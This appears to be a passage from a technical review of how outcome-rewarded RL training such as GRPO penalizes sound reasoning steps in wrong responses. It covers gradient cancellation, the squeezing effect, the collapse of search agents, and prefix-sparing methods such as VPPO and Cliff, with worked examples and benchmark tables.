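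Huang and colleagues expected pooling to suit the larger model because its responses varied more in length. They expected averaging within each response to suit the smaller model because its wrong responses were longer than its right ones by a wider margin. They were right in six of eight comparisons, counting both peak and final scores. They did not track what happened to sound steps, so their results show that length weighting affects training but not whether the effect comes from how those steps are treated.

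### Groups split across several updates

Training software usually fills mini-batches at random, so responses to the same question often end up in different updates. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, each round had 1,024 responses, eight to each of 128 questions, split into four mini-batches of 256. With a random split, fewer than one question in 10,000 would have all eight responses in the same mini-batch.

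If a group has only two right responses, at least two of the four updates contain no right response to that question. Any wrong responses in those updates push down the steps they share with the right ones, and nothing from the same question offsets that push in the same update. For example, two wrong responses to the egg problem would push steps 1 and 2 down by about 1.15 in total.

The successful responses raise the probability of the shared steps again in another mini-batch, but by then the model has changed. Cheng and colleagues argue that the later update therefore cannot exactly reverse the earlier decrease. If each update were small enough, the order of the updates would hardly matter.

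Small leftovers from incomplete cancellation can still matter, because the Adam optimizer divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying every reward by a constant does not change Adam's updates if training has no penalty for drifting from a reference model and the small constant in Adam's formula is negligible. If cancellation shrinks the gradient throughout training, Adam scales up what is left, including pushes that should have cancelled but did not.

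Limits on update size can also block one of two opposing updates to a token. Cheng and colleagues let a token's probability rise by 28% or fall by 20% per round before the limit applies. Suppose a shared token starts a round at 0.50. If early mini-batches raise it above 0.64, further successes no longer raise it, but failures still lower it. If they lower it below 0.40, further failures no longer lower it, but successes still raise it. The limit therefore tends to pull the token's probability back towards its starting value, even if the token belongs to a sound step and should have gained more.

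These limits mostly affect unlikely tokens. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the ratio of new to old probability varies most for these tokens, so they reach the limits more often. For example, an unusual but sound step with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit when its probability rises to 0.0128. Adam can also carry a token past the limit. Fontana and colleagues show that its momentum, a running average of earlier gradients, keeps moving the parameters in the same direction after the push has stopped.

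Slow responses add to the delay. GRPO cannot compute advantages for a group until its last response is complete, and *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that this wait widens the gap between the model that wrote the responses and the model in training. According to *TAILROLL* (2026), several systems, including the one for Kimi k1.5, set unfinished responses aside and complete them in a later step, so an older version of the model writes the opening and a newer version writes the ending. Wrong responses tend to be longer, so they are more likely than correct ones to have these outdated openings, and the openings contain most of the shared steps.

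### The same step in different words

Sullivan and Koller's theorem about shared openings applies only to text that matches token for token. To measure how often responses share such openings, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. With six responses per question, only 12 of 6,700 groups contained no shared opening, and with 36 responses per question, all 1,100 groups contained at least one.

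These counts include any group in which at least two responses begin with the same word. Suppose two responses that have matched so far have a 95% chance of matching at the next token. They will share about 19 tokens on average, and fewer than 1% of such pairs will still match after 100 tokens. Nearly every group would count as having a shared opening, but in responses of 2,000 tokens the theorem would apply to only about 1% of the text.

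The share of tokens inside shared openings would be more informative, but Sullivan and Koller report it only in a graph, where it rises steeply as the model's accuracy levels off. Exact overlap is therefore greatest late in training, when the responses have become more alike. Sullivan and Koller's sampling temperature also increased the overlap. They used 0.75, which favours tokens that are already likely, whereas Cheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used 1.0.

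After the wording of two responses diverges, cancellation depends on how much an update to a token in one response affects the same token in the other. Suppose a failed response to the egg problem says "Four boxes of 6 eggs make 24 eggs", and the model gave "24" a probability of 0.8. A correct response says "4 × 6 = 24", and the model gave "24" a probability of 0.99. With a single alternative at each position, the overlap α between the two prediction errors is 2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.004, while the overlap of the failed response's error with itself is 0.08. Even if the hidden states were identical, a reward on the second "24" would offset only one-twentieth of an equal penalty on the first.

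"Make" and "=" are different tokens, so a push on one would hardly affect the other. Cheng and colleagues found that α was zero for most pairs of tokens, even when both tokens were the same. Opposite pushes on a reworded step can therefore cancel on a few uncertain tokens but not across the whole step, although those few are the tokens that penalties change most.

### Groups with few right responses

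When successes are rare, whether a sound step gains or loses probability can depend on a single response. Suppose a model solves a question 5% of the time. If it samples responses in groups of eight, about two-thirds of the groups have no right response and produce no update. Of the remaining groups, 83% have exactly one right response.

In such a group, the right response has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38. If four of the wrong responses contain some sound step, the total push on that step is +1.13 when the right response also contains it and −1.51 when it does not. If the step is equally common in right and wrong responses, the right one contains it four-sevenths of the time and the push averages to zero. Each individual group still pushes the step strongly up or down, and these pushes can even out only over many visits to similar questions.

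Groups of this kind get rarer as the model improves, but so do groups with any training signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in the middle and late stages of a standard GRPO run, more than half of all tokens were in groups where every response had the same reward. Sound steps aren't penalized in these groups, but earlier penalties on them aren't corrected either.

GRPO's tendency to favour slightly more valuable tokens, which Cheng and colleagues had found, also weakens when a group's rewards are lopsided. They varied the proportion of right responses within the same groups. When nearly all responses were wrong or nearly all were right, the difference in value between boosted and suppressed tokens shrank, and in some cases it reversed, so that the update favoured tokens that lowered the model's chance of success. This is the most direct evidence that GRPO's implicit sorting of good tokens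 from bad ones can fail, and lopsided groups are common on hard questions.

When Cheng and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 96, or the number of responses per question from one to eight, the difference grew most among the quarter of tokens with the highest value.

### Experiments with mini-batches

If cancellation helps a model learn, preventing it should hurt performance. Cheng and colleagues tested this by putting each round's right and wrong responses into separate mini-batches, so that no update contained both, and found that performance dropped substantially.

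The test changed more than cancellation, though. Separated mini-batches make the model alternate between updates that only reward and updates that only penalize, which could destabilize training even if right and wrong responses had no steps in common. The drop shows that training works better when each mini-batch mixes the two kinds of response, but not that penalties on sound steps caused the harm.

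They then tried to improve cancellation in two ways. The first was to keep all eight responses to a question in the same mini-batch. The second was to collect responses until they could build a batch that was half right and half wrong for two of the models, or at least a quarter of each for the smallest. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Standard batches | Groups kept together | Right and wrong balanced | Both changes |
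|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Both changes helped every model, and together they helped more than either did alone. The first model's 7.2-point gain is partly due to its comparison run collapsing during training. The other two models' gains, 4.2 and 1.7 points, are a better guide to what the changes add to a stable run.

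Keeping groups together is the cleaner test, because it uses the same responses and changes only which ones enter an update together. It raised the averages by 1.1 to 4.5 points. Scores rose on easier benchmarks such as MATH-500, but five of the six scores on AIME, the hardest, fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Differences of that size on 30 questions could be due to chance, but there is no sign that better cancellation within groups helped on problems the models usually fail.

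The balanced batches are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues discarded some responses to reach the target mix, so the model trained on a different selection of questions and may have needed more sampling for each update. Balancing also applies to the batch as a whole, so a balanced batch can still contain no correct responses to a particular hard question. Part of the gain could come from replacing uninformative responses with informative ones and have little to do with shared steps.

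### Training without groups

Some methods sample only one response per question, so no cancellation can happen within a question. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* that this cancellation is the main benefit of sampling a group. They say that groups supply a baseline but also prevent "false penalties", where tokens in a failed response are penalized even though they were not wrong.

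The average-push formula still holds without groups, so a sound step that improves the model's chances should gain probability over many samples. But the noise can be much greater. Suppose training compares each response with the average of a whole batch, and that average is 0.5. On a question the model solves 5% of the time, the average squared advantage is then 0.25. With that question's own success rate as the baseline, it would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. A token that makes no difference to the result would therefore get random pushes with about five times the variance.

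*TTPO* (2026), which trains without known answers, creates a similar problem even though it uses groups. It treats the most common answer in a group as right and applies GRPO only to the responses that disagree. The paper notes that this removes the positive updates that would normally protect correct tokens in failed responses, so the method penalizes only the half of the tokens it rates most likely to be mistakes. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which trains on single responses, can optionally restrict penalties to the tokens where the model was least certain.

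Wu, Ma and colleagues report that filtering the penalized tokens makes training on single responses stable. With the filter, two single-response methods did about as well as group-based training on reasoning tasks and better on agent tasks. This supports their view that groups protect sound tokens and that a filter can do the same. However, a filter also reduces the total weight of failures in each update, which alone could make training more stable, regardless of which tokens it spares.

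## Where the removed probability goes

At every point in a response, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. When a penalty makes one token less likely, others must become more likely, and the effect on the model depends on which ones gain. This matters even if the opposite pushes from right and wrong responses cancel perfectly, because they cancel only on what those responses have in common. Where responses take different approaches, some approaches lose probability to others.

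### One penalty, two outcomes

Penalizing a sampled token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. A token whose logit rises can still become less probable if other tokens' logits rise more.

Suppose the model has four options with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. The penalty has an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1. That step size is far larger than in real training, but it makes the effect easy to see.

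| Option | Probability before | Logit change if the first is penalized | Probability after | Logit change if the last is penalized | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | +0.50 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 | +0.30 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.24 | +0.19 | 0.16 |
| Last | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.003 |

Penalizing the first option spreads probability more evenly. About 71% of the probability the first option loses goes to the second, which held 60% of the remaining probability.

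Penalizing the last option has a very different effect. It loses less than 0.01, yet the first option gains 0.06. Most of that gain comes from the second and third options, which received no penalty at all. For small steps, an option other than the penalized one gains only if

its probability + the penalized option's probability > the sum of the squares of all the probabilities

The sum of squares here is about 0.38. If the first option is penalized, all the others pass this test, but if the last is penalized, only the first passes.

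This kind of redistribution helps if the leading option is a sound step. Deng and colleagues suggest this is one reason penalties made correct responses more likely on some questions. If the leading option is itself a mistake, penalizing a rarer mistake can reinforce the leading one, according to *Gradient Coupling* (2025). If the third option is a sound but less common approach, it loses probability because of an error in a response that did not use it.

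Zhu and colleagues, who see this redistribution as a strength, use a formula that also multiplies every change by the penalized token's probability. This factor would make the penalty on the last option one-fiftieth as strong as the penalty on the first. It appears because they differentiate the probability itself. GRPO divides the probability by its value at the time of sampling, which removes the factor, so penalties on unlikely tokens keep their full strength.

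### The squeezing effect in preference training

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this shift towards the leading option the "squeezing effect". They were studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and widens the probability gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. Other researchers had noticed that both responses often became less likely during training, but it was unclear where the probability was going.

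For a simple classifier, Ren and Sutherland proved that penalizing one option always raises the probability of the most likely remaining option. The effect is strongest when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options and when the penalized option is unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in real language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. Almost every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the preferred one. The exception was text made of the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. That was faster than the preferred response's rise during ordinary fine-tuning. Such text is not necessarily a good response. The researchers suggest that the effect may explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat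 themselves.

To remedy this, they fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the penalties would fall on text to which the model assigned high probability. After four passes of DPO, this model's responses were better than the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

Probability can also go to options that were not already the most likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

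They attribute this to the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. Its rows for "No" and "Never" are similar, so pushing away from "Never" also pushes partly away from "No". The difference between the two rows may have little to do with the meaning the words share, and it can raise the probability of an unrelated or opposite word.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In one catastrophic case, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on a test set from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar hidden states prevented this. Deng and colleagues later found the same dependence on similarity in GRPO.

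### Penalties on a model's own samples

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that GRPO, like DPO, uses negative gradients, but applies them to different text. DPO often trains on responses that people or other models wrote, so it can repeatedly penalize text the model would almost never produce. GRPO penalizes responses the model has just sampled, so it rarely penalizes unlikely options. Ren and Sutherland give this as a reason preference training works better on a model's own responses.

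On average, the difference removes the squeeze. In the four-option example, suppose responses fail equally often after every option. Half of the failures follow the first option, and each lowers that option's logit by 0.5. The other half follow the other options, and each raises the first option's logit by 0.5. The first option's average change is therefore zero, as is every other option's. When success rates differ, the average-push formula applies, and the removed probability goes to options that succeed more often than average.

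In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that squeezing nevertheless matters in outcome-rewarded training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and tracked the probabilities of the most likely token, the second most likely and so on. Under GRPO, the models sampled their most likely token more and more often. Positive-only training strengthened this trend, and negative-only training slowed but did not stop it.

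Peng and colleagues interpret the remaining concentration under negative-only training as a sign of squeezing, but their measurements cannot separate squeezing from the effect of successful training. A model that becomes more accurate puts more probability on the steps that work, so some concentration should appear even without squeezing.

Alternatives also disappear for a simpler reason. The average push on an option is proportional to its probability. Suppose two approaches each succeed 30% of the time, the average success rate is 15%, and the model chooses one approach 30% of the time and the other 10%. Their average pushes are +0.045 and +0.015, so the more common approach pulls ahead even though it is no better.

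In a toy task from the same paper, a program makes three choices in a row from four actions, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. The program stores separate logits for each decision point, so shared parameters can't cause interference. GRPO settled on just one of the six. Adding a bonus for varied choices kept all six, but it also made useless actions more likely, and only 48% of attempts succeeded.

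Peng and colleagues' method divides part of each reward among the most likely options and strengthens a penalty only when it falls on the single most likely one. It kept all six sequences, and every attempt succeeded. In experiments with real models on mathematics and logic, it also beat GRPO on pass@k at both small and large k. The method changes how both rewards and penalties are applied, so the improvement does not show how much harm squeezing had done.

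Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, also blame squeezing for a lack of variety after GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and measured pass@128 on AIME 2025 every 100 updates. Pass@128 did not rise steadily in any of the runs. The test has only 30 questions, so some of this unevenness must be chance, and other causes of lost variety would produce the same pattern.

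Their remedy alternates GRPO with a stage in which the model imitates a sample of its own recent responses, including wrong ones, with a preference for those it had assigned low probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised pass@128 on the BRUMO mathematics competition from 53.33% to 63.33%, a gain of three questions out of 30. The gain is small, but it came from a method that raises the probability of some failed responses after GRPO has lowered it.

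### A good strategy can lose even when cancellation is perfect

Suppose a model has three strategies for a type of problem and, for simplicity, chooses among them with a single token at the start of its response. It chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they succeed with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. The model's average success rate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15.

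| Strategy | Probability | Present success rate | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.025 |
| B | 0.3 | 30% | 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.15) = +0.045 |
| C | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.15) = −0.020 |

These pushes are exact averages, so neither noise nor incomplete cancellation explains why strategy A loses probability to B. The push depends only on how often each strategy succeeds now. If A would succeed 90% of the time after enough practice and B could never do much better than 30%, training is moving the model away from its best strategy.

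Defenders of outcome reward can reply that training also teaches the model to carry out A. When a response that uses A succeeds, training reinforces the steps that made it succeed, so A's success rate may rise above the average before the model stops using it.

Training makes the model less likely to choose A but better at carrying it out, and the result depends on which happens faster. Suppose that after choosing A, the model makes a single choice between a right and a wrong ending. The average push on the right ending is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = +0.045, compared with −0.025 on the choice of A. If B and C stay at their present success rates and training follows the average pushes in small steps, A's share falls from 50% to about 40%, then starts to grow because A now succeeds more often than the average response.

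Now suppose A succeeds only 1% of the time at first. The push on the right ending shrinks to 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ +0.005, while the push against choosing A grows to about −0.048. Under the same assumptions, A's share falls below 5% while its success rate is still close to 1%. After that, the model rarely tries A, so it gets little of the training on A that would have made A worthwhile.

Which strategy gains probability therefore depends largely on each one's current success rate and how often the model tries it. With a single choice of ending, B's right ending would receive a push of 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.70 = +0.063, more than A's. If B can improve too, the average that A has to beat rises quickly. Losing A may then do little harm on these problems, since the model has found another good strategy, but it could still matter on others where only A works.

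Training on other questions can also teach the skills that A requires, which can raise A's success rate even while the model rarely uses A on this type of problem. Long strategies are at a disadvantage because several steps usually have to go right before any response earns a reward.

### A best path among penalized neighbours

Sullivan and Koller set up such a competition in a toy task. They trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, to choose left or right four times in a row, which gives 16 possible paths. One path, picked at random, earned a reward of 1. The other paths that began with the same one or two choices earned a negative reward, and the rest earned 0.7.

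In the version where the best path shares its first choice with seven paths that each earn −1, a model that chooses at random after that first choice earns (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75 on average, compared with 0.7 on the other side of the tree. The first choice has the higher expected reward only once the model goes on to complete the best path more than 85% of the time, since 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.7.

Sullivan and Koller compared GRPO with their variant, which makes smaller updates on shared tokens. They used groups of 16 responses, 250 updates and five runs per setting. The table gives the share of responses that followed the best path during the last 50 updates.

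| Choices shared with penalized paths | Reward on penalized paths | GRPO | Their variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 40% | 57% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0% | 38% |

In the setting with the largest gap, GRPO models followed the best path early in training but then stopped. They never learned to complete it reliably enough to make its opening worthwhile, which is consistent with the six-response example. Of the five runs with the variant, only one never exploited the best path.

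The variant weakens the push against the opening relative to the pushes on later choices, which fewer responses share. This gives the model more time to learn the rest of the path, which fits the idea of a race. The effect of the learning rate also fits, since neither method settled on the best path in any setting when the rate was five times higher.

The averages come from only five runs each, and runs tended to either adopt the path or abandon it, so the exact percentages mean little. The variant's lead in all six settings is more convincing. But Sullivan and Koller designed the task to produce this problem. Real mathematics questions rarely offer a choice between a sound approach that nearly always fails at first and another that reliably earns 70% of the reward.

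Sullivan and Koller also trained two real models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They compared the variant with GRPO twice on each model, once with a penalty for drifting from the reference model and once without. The variant's average score was 1.6 to 7.4 points higher than GRPO's in three of the four comparisons and 0.2 points lower in the fourth. In the comparison with the largest gain, GRPO had left the model worse than before training, which made it easy to beat. They did not trace what happened to promising openings in these models, so the tree is their only direct evidence that GRPO abandons them.

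### Search agents and the spiral towards collapse

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* studies real models in which the probability of correct responses falls until training breaks down. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Each response alternates between text the model writes, such as a search query, and passages the search engine returns. GRPO computes the loss only on the text the model writes.

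In their main example, the probability of right responses barely changed at first, while rewards rose. Between about updates 60 and 120, that probability fell slowly as rewards kept improving. It then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the reward collapsed. All four models they tested, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of two sizes, collapsed within 300 updates.

The researchers also repeated Deng and colleagues' single-update test on those of the first 50 training questions that had both right and wrong responses. Between updates 120 and 140, right responses became less likely on more than half of these questions.

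Many of the penalized steps were sound. The researchers counted the first search in a wrong response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a search in a right response. By update 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a correct search. The probability of the first search also fell faster than the probability of the text after it. The first search was initially more probable than the later text, because retrieved passages make the model's next words harder to predict, but by about update 110 it was less probable.

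They describe the decline as a spiral. Penalties on wrong responses lower the probability of similar text in right ones, so the model becomes less certain of both. Its prediction errors then grow, which makes the next penalties stronger. In the egg problem, the overlap α for the shared token "24" was 0.08 when the model gave it a probability of 0.8. If that probability falls to 0.5 in both responses, α rises to 0.50, so an equal penalty does about six times as much damage.

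However, the same uncertainty also strengthens the rewards on shared tokens. A loss of certainty therefore amplifies whichever is already stronger, the rewards or the penalties, and can start a downward spiral only if the penalties are stronger. The researchers' explanation is that wrong responses were consistently less likely than right ones after about update 80, which made the errors on them larger. That could make the penalties outweigh the rewards, but the researchers did not measure the total effect of either on the shared searches.

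Rewards and the share of correct first searches were both rising while the probability of right responses fell, so the early decline did not mean that the model was getting worse at searching. A model can search more successfully while becoming less certain how to word a query. The decline became harmful later, when the first search degenerated into random tokens.

This ending is almost the opposite of squeezing. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, so probability was spreading over many tokens instead of gathering on the most likely one. In the four-option example, probability spreads this way when penalties fall on the most likely option. Correct first searches that many responses share are likely text, so penalizing them could have the same effect. The garbled output that Tang and colleagues saw under negative-only training also suggests that probability moves to unsuitable tokens.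 Response length and the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so longer responses or more searching do not explain the rise in entropy.

Other researchers have suggested that such collapses happen because the software that samples responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, or because unlikely wrong responses produce extreme ratios between new and old probabilities. The paper argues that neither explains why PPO stays comparatively stable on the same kind of task. PPO's token-by-token baseline could reduce the penalty a good first search receives for a later mistake. But PPO differs from GRPO in other ways, so its stability is only indirect evidence that penalizing sound steps causes the collapses.

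The strongest evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse comes from preventing them. The researchers added a term to the training objective that applies whenever a search or other action in a correct response becomes less likely. The term acts only on the tokens responsible for the drop, and it also covers responses from groups in which every reward was the same. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed at about update 200. A weak version delayed the collapse to about update 220, and a version 20 times as strong prevented it for all 500 updates shown.

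| Model | GRPO | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 48.3 |

These figures are percentages of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions. The GRPO scores come from an earlier project's best checkpoints before collapse, so the gains don't come only from comparing against collapsed models. Part of the improvement must still come from being able to train for longer.

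The result supports protecting the probability of right responses in this kind of training, but it does not establish that penalties on sound steps caused the decline. A term that resists falling probabilities would also restrain a collapse with another cause, such as mismatched software. The term leaves the penalties on correct first searches in place and counteracts the damage only in responses with no negative advantage.

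## Whether protecting the good prefix trains better models

The most direct test of whether penalizing sound steps does harm is to remove the penalties and see whether training improves. Several groups have tried this, using different methods to choose which steps to exempt. If the penalties do serious damage, the resulting models should be clearly better. The gains should be smaller, and come mainly from less noisy updates, if rewards for sound steps in correct responses already cancel most of the penalties.

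### Two methods that spare the prefix

Liu and colleagues call their method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). For each question it works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses with numbered steps, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A seven-billion-parameter process reward model scores every step of each wrong response. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
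3. Every token of a right response gets a score of 1. In a wrong response, tokens in the good prefix get a partial score, normally 0.5, and all other tokens get 0.
4. VPPO averages the token scores within each response, averages the results across the group, and subtracts that figure from every token's score. It does not divide by the standard deviation.
5. In one version, if the good prefix still has a negative advantage, VPPO raises it to zero.

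In Cliff, Han and colleagues use a stronger language model as a teacher. The teacher solves the question first. If its answer is right, it compares each wrong response with its own solution to find the first mistaken sentence. If its answer is wrong, training falls back on GRPO. Cliff starts from the GRPO advantages, sets those of the good prefix to zero, and then subtracts the average advantage over all the group's tokens so that the advantages sum to zero again.

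Suppose two responses to the egg problem are right and six are wrong, all have three steps of equal length, and every wrong response fails at the third step. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Method | Right response | Good prefix | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cliff | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| VPPO | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

VPPO and Cliff both move the penalty from the prefix to the error, by an amount that depends on the question. If seven of the eight responses are right, the prefix of the wrong one gets −0.875 under GRPO, −0.42 under VPPO without the floor at zero, and −0.07 under Cliff. This version of VPPO therefore still penalizes sound steps on questions the model usually solves. With prefixes of average length, it rewards sound steps only when fewer than about 40% of the responses are right.

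### Accuracy with VPPO

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with four or eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested the models on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per question. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO | VPPO with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
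| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

The better version of VPPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, beats standard GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on each model. Part of that gain comes from dropping the division, which helps GRPO too. Compared with GRPO without the division, the gain is 1.0 to 1.5 points. When Liu and colleagues kept the division, VPPO beat standard GRPO in only three of six comparisons. They explain that the responses' average scores can be very close, so dividing by their spread inflates the advantages.

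These gains are small, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. They also used whichever of the two versions of VPPO worked better on each type of model, which slightly favours VPPO in the comparison. On the eight-billion-parameter model, about two-thirds of the gain over standard GRPO comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

VPPO also helped when the models had many attempts. On the 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, pass@128 rose from 49.9% to 53.4%, from 53.3% to 59.9%, and from 68.1% to 70.6% on the three models, or by roughly two, four and one and a half questions. A method designed to raise pass@k did about as well at pass@128, but its pass@1 was 1.7 to 5.2 points lower than VPPO's. VPPO's gains at pass@128 fit the argument that penalizing sound openings makes a model abandon workable approaches, although on the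 third model VPPO was slightly behind GRPO at pass@8 and pass@16.

Liu and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that turn information about steps into a single reward for the whole response. One uses the average step score and did worse than GRPO on all three models. The other gives a wrong response more reward if its first error comes later, and it did worse than GRPO on two of the three. With the settings they used, the second method's formula gives a wrong response a reward of at most 0.00005, so it barely differs from GRPO unless every response in the group fails. Its result therefore adds little support to the idea that information about errors helps only if training applies it where the errors are.

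### Learning when every response fails

Unlike GRPO, VPPO can learn from a group in which every response is wrong, because it scores tokens in good prefixes 0.5 and all other tokens 0. If good prefixes make up 34% of the text, the group mean is 0.17, and subtracting it gives the prefix tokens +0.33 and the rest −0.17.

The theorem that shows an exponential saving in samples covers an extreme case of this situation. It assumes two options at every step, a single path to the right answer, and a model that starts by choosing at random. Under outcome reward, this model learns nothing until it happens to complete the whole path, whereas prefix rewards let it learn the steps one at a time, in order. Real models don't start from random guessing, and on a question they already solve once in 20 attempts, they need few samples to get a success.

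The theorem also assumes a perfect error detector and counts a prefix as good only while it follows the path to the answer, so it excludes sound reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer. But in the experiment by Yang, Bai and colleagues on very hard problems, restarting from a correct prefix was no better than starting from scratch. VPPO would make such prefixes more likely, which helps only if the model also learns how to continue from them. Penalizing the wrong step only discourages one continuation.

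Liu and colleagues do not report how much of VPPO's gain comes from groups without a correct response. Cliff's gains come from other groups, because Han and colleagues skip any group in which the checker marks every response wrong.

### Accuracy with Cliff

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which they first fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-Instruct. The three teachers were an unnamed frontier model, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B. The researchers also tried ordinary GRPO and a version in which the teacher graded each response as right or wrong but the whole response still got one advantage. Ranges in the table cover the three teachers.

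| Student and subject | GRPO | GRPO with the teacher's verdicts | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.7 | 61.2–62.4 | 63.7–65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 24.2 | 24.8–25.5 | 25.6–26.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 49.8 | 49.9–50.2 | 50.9–51.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, programming | 21.7 | 22.0–24.9 | 23.3–24.9 |

Cliff beat the version that assigns one advantage to the whole response in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, with both versions using the same student and teacher. The gain therefore comes from locating the error, not merely from having a stronger model grade the answers.

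The mathematics results are more reliable than most in this area because the test sets are larger. On 1,000 held-out questions, the Qwen model scored 49.3% after training with Cliff and the frontier teacher, compared with 42.9% after GRPO. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, but that error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Han and colleagues report only one score per setting. The programming gains over GRPO with the teacher's verdicts are mostly about one point or less and could be due to chance.

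Another experiment varied how much Cliff rewards the prefix. In the standard version, which leaves a small penalty on the prefix, the Qwen model averaged 65.7% in mathematics. The average was 64.7% when the prefix received half the advantage of a right response before the final subtraction, and 64.0% when it received the full advantage. All three versions beat GRPO. Removing most of the penalty was enough to improve on GRPO, and adding a reward did not help further. VPPO's results were similar for partial scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but at 0.9 its average fell to 33.0%, below GRPO.

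Cliff also changes response length. GRPO pushes a model towards longer responses only if the right responses in a group are longer than the wrong ones. Cliff penalizes the end of a wrong response, including the decision to stop writing, more than its beginning. Han and colleagues show that if half of each wrong response is sound, Cliff favours longer text whenever right responses are more than half as long as wrong ones. In their runs, the average length rose from 1,279 to 1,506 tokens. Extra room for reasoning could explain some of the improvement, although the version with the largest prefix reward averaged 1,959 tokens and did worse than standard Cliff.

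### Sparing tokens without an error detector

VPPO and Cliff use another model to locate the error, which adds information that outcome reward lacks. They could therefore succeed because this information is useful, even if the penalties outcome reward puts on sound steps do little harm. Two other methods use only the responses and their final scores.

Deng and colleagues look for tokens in wrong responses whose penalties would most harm right ones. For each token, they add up its estimated effect on every token of every right response in the group, using the products of prediction errors and hidden states from their theorem. They set a threshold based on how strongly the right responses' own tokens affect one another. If a token's total is above the threshold, they multiply its penalty by 2 × |0.5 − p|, where p is the share of responses that are right. With two right responses out of eight,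 this halves the penalty, and with four it removes it.

The calculation adds little time, about 22 seconds to a 522-second update in one case. It checks whether a step resembles text in correct responses, not whether the step is valid, so it cannot protect a sound approach that no correct response in the group used. Liu and colleagues were most worried about this case.

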